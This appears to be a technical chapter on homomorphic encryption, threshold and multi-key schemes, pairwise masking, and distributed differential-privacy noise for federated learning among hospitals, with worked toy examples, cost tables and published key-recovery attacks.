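Experts drew different conclusions. Before seeing the paper, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and he expected a return to unstructured lattices with larger keys. In a later update, which Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he stressed that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in k, which matters more for ML-KEM than for schemes with k = 1. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, sees no threat to today's systems but recommends parameters large enough to withstand further progress by AI.

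There were also new attacks for ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), written mostly by ChatGPT, derives one from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. The attack beats exponential time only at astronomical sizes, and only by a slowly growing factor in the exponent. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves a similar result for unstructured LWE, with a running time of 2 to a power proportional to N / ln ln N. For N = 32,768, that fraction is about 14,000, so the attack is far slower than existing ones, which take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

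None of these results lets anyone read an encrypted update today, but an attacker can store ciphertexts and wait for a better algorithm or a quantum computer, which is a serious concern for medical data. Switching to unstructured LWE would sacrifice most of the efficiency of packing. CIRG advises users of the current standards to choose the highest security level that is practical for them and to design systems whose schemes are easy to replace. Under the 2018 limits for homomorphic encryption, moving from 128-bit to 192-bit security at N = 16,384 cuts q from 438 bits to 305 and the number of consecutive multiplications from seven to four, though hospitals that only add up their updates can easily use the higher level.

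## What can be computed under encryption, and at what cost

Summing encrypted updates takes only additions, which are fast, so the main overhead is the size of the ciphertexts. Running a trained model on encrypted inputs is harder because it requires many multiplications in a row. Training entirely under encryption is harder still, because it repeats that work for every batch, runs the network backwards as well as forwards, and keeps the model's parameters encrypted throughout.

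### The size of an encrypted update

An update to a model with 10 million parameters takes up 40 MB as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Suppose a client encrypts it with CKKS, using N = 4,096 and a 109-bit modulus q. Each ciphertext consists of two polynomials, so its size is

2 × 4,096 × 109 bits = 892,928 bits, or about 0.112 MB

At 2,048 values per ciphertext, the update needs 4,883 ciphertexts, which total 545 MB, nearly 14 times the original size. If the aggregator only adds ciphertexts, the client can use all 4,096 coefficients and send half as much, 273 MB. Each client also has to download an encrypted result as large as its upload. *FedML-HE* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) cites an increase of about 15 times in both communication and computation as common.

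For N = 4,096, a 109-bit q is at the 2018 limit for 128-bit security and slightly above the newer limit from Bossuat and colleagues, but sums can be computed with a smaller q. When every coefficient holds a value, each encrypted value takes up twice as many bits as q, whatever N is. A 60-bit q therefore shrinks the update to 150 MB, and it is also within the 2018 limit for 192-bit security. With a scaling factor of 2⁴⁰, it allows totals of up to about 500,000, and the encryption errors of ten hospitals add up to less than 0.000002.

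The default settings in *FedML-HE* need a larger q, because they leave it to the aggregator to multiply each client's parameters by its weight.

### Quantisation and batching

BatchCrypt, a 2020 system, reduces the overhead through quantisation and batching (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026, *SecureDrive-FL*). Quantisation rounds each parameter to one of a few levels. Batching then places many rounded parameters side by side in one message.

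For example, one hospital has the values 4 and 1, and another has 9 and 3. The first encrypts 4,001 and the second encrypts 9,003. The sum is 13,004, which splits into the two totals, 13 and 4. The zeros leave room for carries, and clients can handle negative values by adding a constant before encryption and subtracting the added constants from the total.

Packing several parameters into each ciphertext saves the most with Paillier, which BatchCrypt uses. A Paillier ciphertext takes up 768 bytes even if it holds a single parameter, so an update of 10 million parameters, encrypted separately, would take up 7.7 GB. If ten clients round their parameters to 8 bits, the sum for each parameter is at most 2,550, which fits in 12 bits. A 3,072-bit message has room for 255 such sums, so each client encrypts 39,216 messages instead of 10 million.

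| Form of the update | Size |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted, 32 bits per parameter | 40 MB |
| Unencrypted, 8 bits per parameter | 10 MB |
| CKKS, 109-bit q, 2,048 values per ciphertext | 545 MB |
| CKKS, 109-bit q, 4,096 values per ciphertext | 273 MB |
| CKKS, 60-bit q, 4,096 values per ciphertext | 150 MB |
| Paillier, one parameter per ciphertext | 7,680 MB |
| Paillier, 255 8-bit parameters per ciphertext | 30 MB |

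Rounding to 256 levels loses information. If the clients allow changes between −1 and 1, the levels are about 0.008 apart, and most changes late in training may be smaller than that. The clients therefore have to agree on a narrow range and clip changes outside it.

### Encrypting only part of the update

*FedML-HE* saves space by encrypting only the parameters that seem to reveal the most. Each client measures how strongly each parameter's gradient responds to a change in the correct label. The clients encrypt these scores, the aggregator combines them, and all clients then encrypt the same parameters for the rest of training. In the example with the 109-bit q and 2,048 values per ciphertext, encrypting 10% of the parameters cuts the update from 545 MB to about 91 MB, of which 36 MB is unencrypted. Jin and colleagues report that their method cut overhead about 10-fold for the image model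 ResNet-50 and up to 40-fold for the language model BERT.

In gradient inversion tests on a small image network, encrypting the most sensitive 10% of parameters stopped the attack, whereas a random selection had to cover 42.5%. On BERT, encrypting the most sensitive 30% gave better protection than encrypting a random 75%. The paper recommends encrypting the most sensitive 30% along with the first and last layers.

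The image attack is an early one, from 2019, and relies on dummy data. An attacker can also use linear algebra to extract information from the entries that remain readable. In the earlier example, the input (2, −1, 3) produced the gradient columns (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6). Suppose the client encrypts the three of these six entries that are largest in magnitude. The attacker can still read −0.4 and 0.2 in the second column. Since each column is a multiple of the input, the attacker learns that the first input value is −2 times the second.

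Jin and colleagues also give a formal argument, which assumes that clients add Laplace noise to every unencrypted parameter and that the parameters' sensitivities are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. Under these assumptions, encrypting the most sensitive fraction p of parameters multiplies the total ε by (1 − p)². The factor is 0.81 for p = 10%, so most of the privacy loss remains, and 0.49 for p = 30%. Without the noise, the argument gives no guarantee. *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) describes the evidence for selective encryption as almost entirely empirical.

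*SecureDrive-FL* does add noise. It trains a model with 2.2 million parameters to recognise distracted drivers. Each client trains with DP-SGD, encrypts the entries of its update that are at least as large as the noise's standard deviation of 1.45, and sends the rest unencrypted. This partial encryption added 8–10% to the running time of DP-SGD in a simulation on one computer.

The threshold does not reliably identify sensitive entries. The clipped gradients of a batch of 32 have a combined length of at most 38, or about 0.03 per parameter if spread evenly. The noise is about 50 times larger, so it largely determines which entries pass the threshold. Protection for the readable part depends on the noise, and the total ε of about 48.9 is far too high to guarantee much.

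Each client also sends an unencrypted list of the positions it has encrypted. Without noise, this list could leak information. In a text model with one parameter per word, for example, it would show which words changed the model most.

Gül and colleagues also simulated an attacker who alters updates in transit. Accuracy fell to 10.4% with DP-SGD alone, but was 78.2% with selective encryption. Encryption does not prevent tampering, so the difference may come from another part of the system, which discards a round if the model's loss on test data jumps.

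Hospitals with good network connections can encrypt the whole update, since 150 MB per round is manageable. For a model with eight billion parameters, the same settings would produce 120 GB per round. Training only a small adapter would avoid most of that traffic without exposing any part of the update.

### Small models on encrypted inputs

A hospital may want to use a model on someone else's server without revealing its patients' data. The server's owner knows the model's parameters, so the server can multiply the encrypted inputs by them in unencrypted form. This takes less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts, but the non-linear functions between the layers still use up levels.

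The fraud detector that Kun compiled with HEIR took 2 seconds to run under encryption on one processor thread, compared with 0.5 milliseconds unencrypted. The first layer alone took about 1.2 seconds. Three larger models took much longer and needed 60–90 GiB of memory.

| Model | Encrypted time, one thread |
|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector | 2 seconds |
| Network anomaly detector | 30 seconds |
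| Advertising recommender | 5 minutes |
| Spoken keyword detector, 10 layers | 20 minutes |

These times exclude network delays, the creation and upload of each user's keys, and the server's one-time preparation for each model.

Graphics processors (GPUs) make encrypted computation much faster, because one operation on a ciphertext consists of thousands of similar operations on its coefficients, and a GPU can do many of them at once. Kun's colleagues ran the recommender in about half a second on one GPU, 600 times faster than on the single thread. The unencrypted version takes 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the encrypted one is still about 50 times slower, even on a more powerful machine. Kun expects even greater speedups from FPGAs, whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and from custom chips.

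### A language model on encrypted prompts

On 30 November 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, a research preview that runs the language model Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted prompts. De Poorter (2026) describes Bel-0 in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* as the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Bel-0 uses eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and generates about two tokens per second, or 1.7 according to Belfort's *Current limitations*.

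*Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system in which the client's software encrypts the prompt. The server then computes all 32 layers and chooses the next token under encryption, with bootstrapping in every layer. The paper reports that the first token arrives after 4.8 seconds and a 100-token answer takes about a minute. That is about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption, but 20 times faster than the best academic prototype. Over 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model only about 85 times (0.028%).

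In Bel-0, a prompt can have at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together at most 513. The server must store encrypted intermediate results for every earlier token in GPU memory, so longer texts require more memory and more computation per token. Bel-0 also keeps no history, so it processes a follow-up question without the earlier exchange.

The cost is harder to determine. Faisal puts it at more than 600 times that of an ordinary model, but also gives figures of 2,800 tokens per dollar for the encrypted model and 5.6 million for the ordinary one, a ratio of 2,000. Belfort describes the 2,800 as an estimate for several users sharing one GPU, whereas the preview serves one user at a time on eight GPUs. If a B200 costs $4 an hour to rent, the preview generates about 190 tokens per dollar, which makes it nearly 30,000 times as expensive as the ordinary model. Most of the difference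 between the slowdown and the increase in cost arises because an ordinary server can answer many users at once.

The preview does not yet keep prompts private. De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key, but according to Belfort, all users share one secret key, and the company has published the seed that generates it. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it. Faisal reports that Belfort stores the shared key on its own servers. The company warns users to enter only test data.

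This is a shortcut in the demonstration, and testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys. Each user who does so must first upload about 45 GB of evaluation keys, the public keys that the server needs for operations such as relinearisation and rotation. Generating these keys takes about an hour, and uploading them at 100 megabits per second takes another hour. After that, a request with a 100-token answer adds only about 1.4 MB of traffic.

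Even with individual keys, the server would see when a request arrives, how large it is and the network address it comes from. It could also run a different model from the one promised, because Bel-0 provides no proof of correct computation.

Belfort plans to release a model with 27 billion parameters in 2027, designed for encryption, with fewer but wider layers. It also plans dedicated hardware that it hopes will, by 2029, make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. Bel-0 does not show that the company can reach these targets.

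### Training without ever decrypting the model

When clients encrypt only their updates, they still decrypt each new model to train it. *POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) presents a system in which nobody sees the model at any stage. Each party keeps its data unencrypted on its own computer and combines it with the encrypted model parameters.

1. The parties agree on the design of the network and the number of rounds. They create a public key, and each keeps a share of the matching secret key.
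2. One party encrypts the starting parameters and sends them to the others.
3. Each party runs the network forwards on a batch of its own records, then backwards to compute an encrypted gradient.
4. The parties pass their gradients along a tree, adding them up under encryption on the way.
5. The party at the root updates the encrypted parameters and starts the next round.

In the first layer, a party multiplies encrypted parameters by unencrypted data. The result is encrypted, so every later layer and most of the backward pass have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. When the ciphertexts run out of multiplication levels, the parties jointly bootstrap them using their key shares, which requires all the parties to be online.

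Rotations also require a lot of computation. Sav and colleagues reduce their number by packing one layer's parameters by rows and the next layer's by columns, so each layer's output is already arranged correctly for the next.

| Network | Parties | Records | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 23 input values | 10 | 30,000 | 8.7 minutes |
| 3 layers, handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | 1.4 hours |
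| Convolutional network, small photographs | 50 | 60,000 | 175 hours |

Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. However, the networks were tiny, with only about 55,000 parameters in the one for handwritten digits. The times are also from 2020, before the recent progress on GPUs.

POSEIDON protects a party's data even if all the others pool what they know, as long as everyone follows the protocol. A party that submits a poisoned gradient would be very hard to catch, because nobody can read the gradients or test the model. The parties also cannot see whether the loss is falling, so they stop after a fixed number of passes over the data. If the inputs to a polynomial approximation drift outside the interval where it is accurate, training could fail without anyone noticing until the end.

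Yıldırım and colleagues propose releasing noisy copies of the model for inspection while training continues on the exact encrypted version. Inspecting the model this way doesn't reduce the accuracy of the final model, but each copy reveals something about the data. In their experiments, the estimated privacy improved when they inspected the model less often.

Once training ends, the parties can decrypt the model or leave it encrypted. If they leave it encrypted, all the key holders must cooperate on every prediction. The person asking must also have every input the model uses, as *Secure Inference for Vertically Partitioned Data Using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) points out. This makes prediction impossible for a patient whose test results are split between two hospitals that will not share them.

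### From encrypted answers to encrypted training

Bel-0 shows that an encrypted computation can pass through every layer of a model with eight billion parameters and remain accurate. Before that, it was reasonable to doubt whether the errors could be controlled at this scale.

Training such a model under encryption would still be far harder. Belfort's server can read Llama's parameters, whereas POSEIDON has to encrypt them. With the CKKS settings for N = 32,768 in the previous section, each parameter would need about 440 bytes, so the whole model would need 3.5 terabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes unencrypted. The backward pass also takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and gradients vary widely in size, which makes it hard to choose ranges for the polynomials.

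Suppose hospitals want to fine-tune the model on 10 million tokens of medical notes. If Bel-0 can process 128 tokens in the 4.8 seconds it takes to produce its first token, one forward pass over the notes would take more than four days on eight GPUs, even with unencrypted parameters. Freezing the main model and encrypting only a small adapter could avoid most of the storage, but neither Bel-0 nor POSEIDON has tested this.

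Most consortia don't need encrypted training. If the hospitals are allowed to see each new model, they can train on their own unencrypted data at full speed and encrypt only the updates.

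## Who holds the decryption key

Someone has to decrypt the sum of the encrypted updates, but a key that decrypts the sum also decrypts each update, so the aggregator must not have it. In the simplest arrangement, every hospital has a copy of the same secret key and decrypts the sum itself.

### One colluding hospital is enough

In the toy example of BFV encryption, the hospitals share the secret key s = 3, and hospital A sent the ciphertext (−134, 112). If hospital B tells the aggregator the key, the aggregator can compute −134 + 3 × 112 = 202, then divide by Δ = 100 and round to get A's value, 2. It can do the same to every other hospital's update, including those it stored in earlier rounds. A thief who copies the key from any hospital's computer can also give it to the aggregator, so each new member makes the arrangement weaker.

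The hospitals could give the key to an outside body instead, but that body might collude with the aggregator. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, still consider a shared key the simplest and most efficient choice for hospitals that trust one another. They require that no client colludes with the aggregator, that nobody can intercept the ciphertexts, and that the aggregator never sees a decrypted result. The last requirement comes from a weakness that also affects more careful arrangements.

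### Threshold encryption step by step

Threshold encryption splits the key so that nobody ever has all of it. In the version that Morona-Mínguez and colleagues presented at a 2024 conference on federated learning, every client must help decrypt.

1. **Key shares.** Each client i picks its own secret s_i. The full key is the sum s = Σ s_i, which nobody computes.
2. **Collective public key.** The clients agree on a random polynomial p₁, and each publishes −p₁·s_i + e_i, where the small error e_i hides s_i. These values add up to p₀ = −p₁·s + e, so (p₀, p₁) is an ordinary public key for s.
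3. **Encryption.** Each client encrypts its update with the collective public key.
4. **Summation.** The aggregator adds the ciphertexts to get (c₀, c₁).
5. **Partial decryption.** Each client computes h_i = s_i·c₁ + noise and sends the result.
6. **Combination.** Adding c₀ and all the h_i gives c₀ + c₁·s plus the noise. Dividing by Δ and rounding gives the sum of the updates.

Suppose the toy key, 3, is the sum of three shares. The ciphertexts from A and B add up to (−199, 268), and C helps decrypt this sum although it sent no update this time.

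| Hospital | Key share | Share × 268 | Noise | Partial decryption (mod 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1,340 | 7 | 347 |
| B | −4 | −1,072 | −12 | 916 |
| C | 2 | 536 | 9 | 545 |

The partial decryptions add up to 1,808, or 808 modulo 1,000. Adding −199 gives 609, which rounds to 6, the sum of 2 and 4. Without the noise, anyone could work out a hospital's share from its partial decryption and the public number 268.

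Even if the aggregator and all but one of the clients pool their secrets, they cannot decrypt the remaining client's ciphertext. But they can still find that client's update by subtracting their own updates from the sum, as with any secure aggregation.

The protocol also assumes the aggregator follows the rules. A malicious aggregator could send out A's ciphertext in place of the sum, and the other hospitals would help decrypt it without noticing. They can prevent this if they all see the individual ciphertexts and add them themselves.

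### When a hospital is offline

If one client fails to answer in the all-party version, nobody can decrypt the sum. In t-of-n schemes, any t of the n clients can decrypt it. These schemes use Shamir's secret sharing, which makes the key the value of a polynomial at x = 0. For example, the line 3 + 2x can share the key 3 among three hospitals so that any two can use it. The hospitals receive the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 5, 7 and 9. The first two could recover the key as 2 × 5 − 7 = 3, and the last two as 3 × 7 − 2 × 9 = 3. To decrypt, they instead apply these multipliers to their partial decryptions, which avoids reconstructing the key.

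Tolerating absences weakens protection against collusion. With a 7-of-10 scheme, three hospitals can be offline, but any seven that collude can decrypt every individual ciphertext they obtain. If decryption required all ten, the same seven would learn only the sum of the other three updates.

Multi-key schemes avoid the joint setup because each client generates its keys independently. The aggregator combines ciphertexts made under different keys. Everyone whose data went into the result must then help decrypt it by providing a partial decryption with added noise, as *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) explains. In general-purpose multi-key schemes, ciphertexts grow with the number of keys. Versions designed for averaging are more compact, but unlike threshold schemes, they cannot compute a median, for example.

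### How a decrypted result can reveal the key

The standard test of an encryption scheme is indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. The attacker picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The scheme passes if the attacker cannot tell which message was encrypted. The main homomorphic schemes pass, but the attacker in this test never sees a decrypted result, whereas federated learning produces one in every round.

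*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) introduced a stricter test called IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker can also choose computations on the ciphertexts and see the decrypted results. The attacker sees a result only if both candidate messages lead to the same answer, because different answers could immediately reveal which message was encrypted (*Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) sets out the rules). The attacker may not alter any ciphertext. If decryption is always exact, these extra powers don't help, because the attacker could have calculated the answer from the messages.

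CKKS fails the stricter test because it leaves the encryption error in the result. In the toy example, it would return 6.05, where BFV returns 6. The attacker, who already knows the ciphertext (−199, 268), multiplies 6.05 by Δ to get 605 and solves −199 + 268s = 605 to find the key, s = 3. A real key has thousands of coefficients, but a single ciphertext usually supplies enough equations to find them all.

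Li and Micciancio attacked the CKKS code in four widely used libraries, HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE. They computed variances and other common functions on encrypted numbers and recovered the key within seconds. At most settings, the attack worked in all 100 runs. It failed in some runs with unusually large numbers or high precision because rounding introduced errors into the equations, but they showed that a slower attack should work in those cases in theory.

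In one example, a cloud service computes statistics on encrypted records from many hospitals. An investigator who receives one legitimate answer could recover the key and expose the whole database. A federated learning aggregator that receives the ciphertexts and then distributes the decrypted model is in a similar position, so a shared key is unsafe when the aggregator sees the result.

### Attacks on exact and threshold schemes

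BFV, BGV and TFHE round the error away, so researchers at first believed these schemes were safe. In 2024, Checri, Sirdey and colleagues showed in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* how to measure the hidden error by making decryption fail.

Suppose the attacker has a toy encryption of zero whose error is 3, but doesn't know the error. Adding 16 copies of it gives an error of 48, and the result still decrypts to 0. With 17 copies the error is 51, which exceeds the limit of 50, and the result decrypts to 1. The error must be between 50/17 and 50/16, so it is 3. Comparing pairs of ciphertexts shows which errors have the same sign. Enough known errors turn the ciphertexts into ordinary linear equations for the key.

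The table shows some of the attacks that Checri and colleagues ran on a laptop.

| Library and scheme | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TFHElib, TFHE | 146,072 | 0.2 seconds |
| SEAL, BFV | 664,138 | 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Lattigo, BFV with five key holders | 1,137,984 | 18 minutes 20 seconds |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 6,630,736 | 75 minutes 30 seconds |

HElib resisted the attack because it estimates the error in each ciphertext and does not decrypt when the estimate is too high. The t-of-n schemes are as exposed as the all-party scheme, since every client that helps to decrypt sees the result. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) published similar attacks at about the same time.

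An update of 10 million parameters fills 2,442 ciphertexts at 4,096 values each, so about 410 rounds of training would involve a million decryptions. The ciphertexts decrypted in training would not normally be the ones an attacker needs. However, in *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning*, Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025) adapted the attack to federated training and found that either the server or a single client could recover the key with very little effect on the model.

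One defence is to choose parameters that make decryption errors practically impossible for the agreed computation. A reply in the OpenFHE forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks* attributes the attack's success to the library's settings. A user who doubles a ciphertext n times might specify n additions, although the error grows as if there were 2ⁿ. For TFHE, Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) note that a negligible failure rate in bootstrapping stops the existing attacks. Checri and colleagues estimated that lowering this rate from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ would lengthen each bootstrapping from 40 to 60 milliseconds.

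### Smudging noise

Threshold schemes need a further defence, because the partial decryptions reveal the error before anyone rounds it away. Each client therefore adds smudging noise large enough to hide the error. Suppose the error is 5 and the noise is a random whole number between -500 million and 500 million. The error shifts the billion-wide range of possible sums by only 5, so an attacker who sees one sum learns almost nothing about the error.

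Checri and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise with a variance 2^λ times that of the ciphertext's error, where λ is the security level. For λ = 128, the noise's standard deviation is 2⁶⁴ times the error's. An attacker who can obtain the same decryption repeatedly with fresh noise can average the noise out, but the number of repetitions needed grows with the square of the noise's standard deviation and is about 2¹²⁸ at the recommended level.

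Software often adds far less noise. In the attack on Lattigo, the library used its default smudging noise, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Checri and colleagues found that even 2³⁰, a value suggested in the library's examples, would not stop a slower version of the attack. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models with threshold CKKS, uses noise only eight times as large as the error in a fresh ciphertext. The paper acknowledges that this is less than the security proof requires and that repeated queries can average the noise away.

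Larger noise requires a larger ciphertext modulus q. For BFV with five key holders, Checri and colleagues found that the larger parameters made multiplications 1.1 to 4.3 times slower. They also argued that smudging makes CKKS unattractive for threshold use, because noise of around 2⁶⁴ would swamp ordinary 64-bit data.

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues tested this argument in their 2024 paper. CKKS can keep its precision (the number of reliable bits in each result) if clients use a larger scaling factor Δ, which makes the data larger relative to the noise. This requires a larger q, but so does BFV. They timed one round for a model with 1.6 million parameters on a single processor thread.

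| | BFV or CKKS, 16 clients | BFV, 32 clients | CKKS, 32 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45 bits | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Size of q | 240 bits | 300 bits | 270 bits |
| Encryption by one client | 1.1 s | 2.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Summation | 0.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Decryption by one client | 2.5 s | 5.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Total | 3.9 s | 8.7 s | 8.0 s |

CKKS was therefore as good as BFV for averaging and slightly better at very high precision. The table may overstate the resources both schemes need, because the paper's own noise bound allows a q of about 142 bits in the first column. Model updates also need much less than 45 bits of precision.

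### Removing the error instead of hiding it

In September 2026, the same group published a protocol that does not need large smudging noise. A client that encrypts with its own secret key rather than a public key knows the error it added, so it can subtract that error during decryption and add a small new one.

The clients first generate random values r_i that add up to zero, and keep them secret. They also agree on a new public random polynomial a for each ciphertext in each round. Client i, with update m_i, sends two messages:

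- **Encryption:** b_i = −a·(s_i + r_i) + e_i + Δm_i
- **Partial decryption:** h_i = a·s_i − e_i + ẽ_i, where ẽ_i is the new error

Adding one client's two messages gives Δm_i + ẽ_i − a·r_i, where the last term hides the update. When the aggregator adds the messages from all the clients, the a·r_i terms cancel, which leaves the sum of the updates and a small error. The original errors have disappeared, so smudging noise is not needed to hide them.

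The ciphertexts are also smaller. Everyone knows a, so each client sends one polynomial instead of two, and q can be much smaller. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues calculate that threshold ciphertexts are 3.3 to 16 times as large, with the greatest difference at low precision. For 32 clients and 16.4 million parameters, a round took about 6 seconds with the new protocol, 38 seconds with threshold BFV and 53 seconds with threshold CKKS. Preparing the r_i took less than a second per client even with 512 clients.

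The new protocol can compute only weighted sums, and its security proof assumes that everyone follows the rules. If a client disappears after the others have encrypted their updates, the r_i no longer cancel, and the remaining clients have to start again with new values.

### Masks that cancel

Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google had already used random values that cancel in a 2017 secure aggregation protocol, which needs no homomorphic encryption. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

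In the three-hospital example, the first parameter is multiplied by 1,000 and calculated modulo 1,000. Hospitals A and B share the mask 317, A and C share 842, and B and C share 128.

| Hospital | Value | Masks | Sent to the aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | + 317 + 842 | 199 |
| B | −60 | − 317 + 128 | 751 |
| C | 60 | − 842 − 128 | 90 |

The three messages add up to 1,040, or 40 modulo 1,000, which is the correct sum. Each message looks like a random number to the aggregator. Each pair of clients agrees on a short secret and expands it into as many random numbers as it needs, so the clients do not have to exchange masks that are as long as the update.

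If B's phone loses its connection before sending anything, the messages from A and C add up to 289 instead of 100, because the masks they share with B remain in the sum. Each client therefore splits its secrets among the others at the start, using Shamir's scheme. The remaining clients can then send the aggregator the shares it needs to reconstruct B's masks and subtract them.

That creates a new risk, since B's message might just be late. If it arrives after the aggregator has reconstructed the masks, the aggregator can read B's value. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and splits it among the others too. For each client, the survivors reveal either the pairwise secrets or the second mask, but never both. A malicious aggregator could tell some clients that B has dropped out and others that B is still there. To prevent this, a stronger version of the protocol makes the clients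 sign a common list of survivors.

### Masks or encryption

The table compares the methods for 32 clients, 10 million parameters and about 20 bits of precision. The sizes are calculated from the settings in the 2026 comparison and, for masks, from sending 21 bits per parameter.

| | Pairwise masks | Multi-secret-key encryption | All-party threshold BFV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of the update | 26 MB | 53 MB | 300 MB |
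| Upload for unmasking or decryption | A few kilobytes | 53 MB | 150 MB |
| Exchanges per training round | 4 | 2, after setup | 2, after setup |
| If a client drops out | The others remove its masks | The clients start again | Nobody can decrypt |
| Who must see the sum | The aggregator | The clients | The clients |

Masks are the obvious choice for phones, which have slow connections and often drop out. The main drawback of masks is the computation they require, because in the original protocol each client generates a full-length mask for every other client. Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues reduced this in 2020 by pairing each client with only a few others. Masks also do not depend on Ring-LWE, so a consortium worried about the new quantum algorithm for structured lattices can change how pairs agree on their secrets without changing the rest of the protocol.

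When clients use masks, the aggregator sees the sum in every round, so it can study each intermediate model. With either form of encryption, the clients can keep the models from the aggregator by sending their partial decryptions to one of the clients instead. Hospitals that want this and only need averages can use the multi-secret-key protocol, which uploads about a quarter as much data as threshold BFV. Threshold encryption is worth its larger ciphertexts when the aggregator has to do more than add, as in POSEIDON, where the model stays encrypted.

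## Adding privacy noise to encrypted sums

Masks and threshold encryption both let somebody read an exact sum, which can expose a person. In a text model with one parameter per word, the sum of 100 phones' updates is zero for every word that nobody typed. If the entry for a rare surname is not zero, at least one of the 100 owners typed it. Colluding clients and membership inference also remain threats.

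Differential privacy limits all of these attacks, provided the clients clip their updates and somebody adds noise before anyone reads the sum. The aggregator could add the noise to the encrypted sum with a single homomorphic addition, but it would then know the noise and could pass it to a client, who could subtract it from the decrypted result. If the clients generate the noise together, nobody knows the total noise.

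### Sharing out the noise

The sum of independent Gaussian noise terms is also Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of their variances. If the sum of 100 clients' updates needs noise with a standard deviation of 10, which is a variance of 100, each client adds noise with a variance of 1 to its clipped update before encrypting it.

The noise in a single client's message gives it little protection. If the clients clip their updates to a length of 2.5, one round has a guarantee of ε = 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵ against anyone who sees only the sum. Against someone who can read one client's message, the guarantee weakens to ε = 13.2, because the noise is ten times smaller. The encryption therefore has to hide each message until it has been added to the others. If an attacker stored the ciphertexts and broke the encryption years later, only the weaker guarantee would apply.

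When a client drops out, its noise is missing from the sum, and colluding clients can subtract their own noise. If up to 20 of the 100 clients might drop out or collude, the remaining 80 must supply the whole variance of 100. Each client then adds noise with a variance of 1.25, or a standard deviation of 1.12.

| Clients that may drop out or collude | Noise per client | Noise in the sum if all 100 take part |
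|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| Up to 20 | 1.12 | 11.2 |
| All but one | 10 | 100 |

The last row is the local model, in which every client protects itself alone. With encryption, the sum has nearly 90% less noise than in the local model if 80 clients are reliable, but the reduction is smaller for small groups. If ten hospitals want the same total of 10 and any nine might collude, each must add the full 10, and the sum has noise of 31.6. If they expect at most five to collude, each adds 4.5, and the noise in the sum falls to 14.1.

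Grivet Sébert, Sirdey and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Data from all Parties*, suggest multiplying the total noise by 1 − χ in the privacy calculation when a share χ of the clients collude. This is more cautious than necessary. If 100 clients each add independent noise with variance 1, the total noise has a standard deviation of 10. When 20 of them reveal their noise, the formula reduces this to 8, but adding up the remaining variances gives a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9.

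Shared noise also depends on every client adding its part. A client could leave its noise out to get a more accurate model, and detecting this takes further cryptography.

### Whole numbers instead of fractions

BFV and pairwise masks work with integers modulo some number t, so the clients have to convert fractional updates and noise into integers. If each client adds Gaussian noise and rounds the result, the privacy proof becomes more complicated. Noisy values of 0.4 and 0.4 both round to 0 and give a total of 0, while 0.7 and 0.1 round to 1 and 0 and give a total of 1. The exact total is 0.8 in both cases, so the rounded total cannot be computed from the exact total alone. The rounding is therefore not post-processing of the noisy sum, and the guarantee for Gaussian noise does not carry over automatically.

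Clients can avoid this by rounding first and then adding integer noise. Such noise can come from the discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each integer k a probability proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²), the usual bell curve evaluated only at whole numbers. The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, so Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, derived a separate privacy guarantee for such sums.

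Skellam noise is easier to add up. It is the difference between two independent counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of chance events in a fixed period. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so two counts with a mean of 0.5 give Skellam noise with a variance of 1. If 100 clients each add this noise independently, the total is also Skellam noise, equivalent to the difference between two counts with a mean of 50, and its standard deviation is 10. With either distribution, the guarantee approaches the Gaussian one as the integers represent finer steps.

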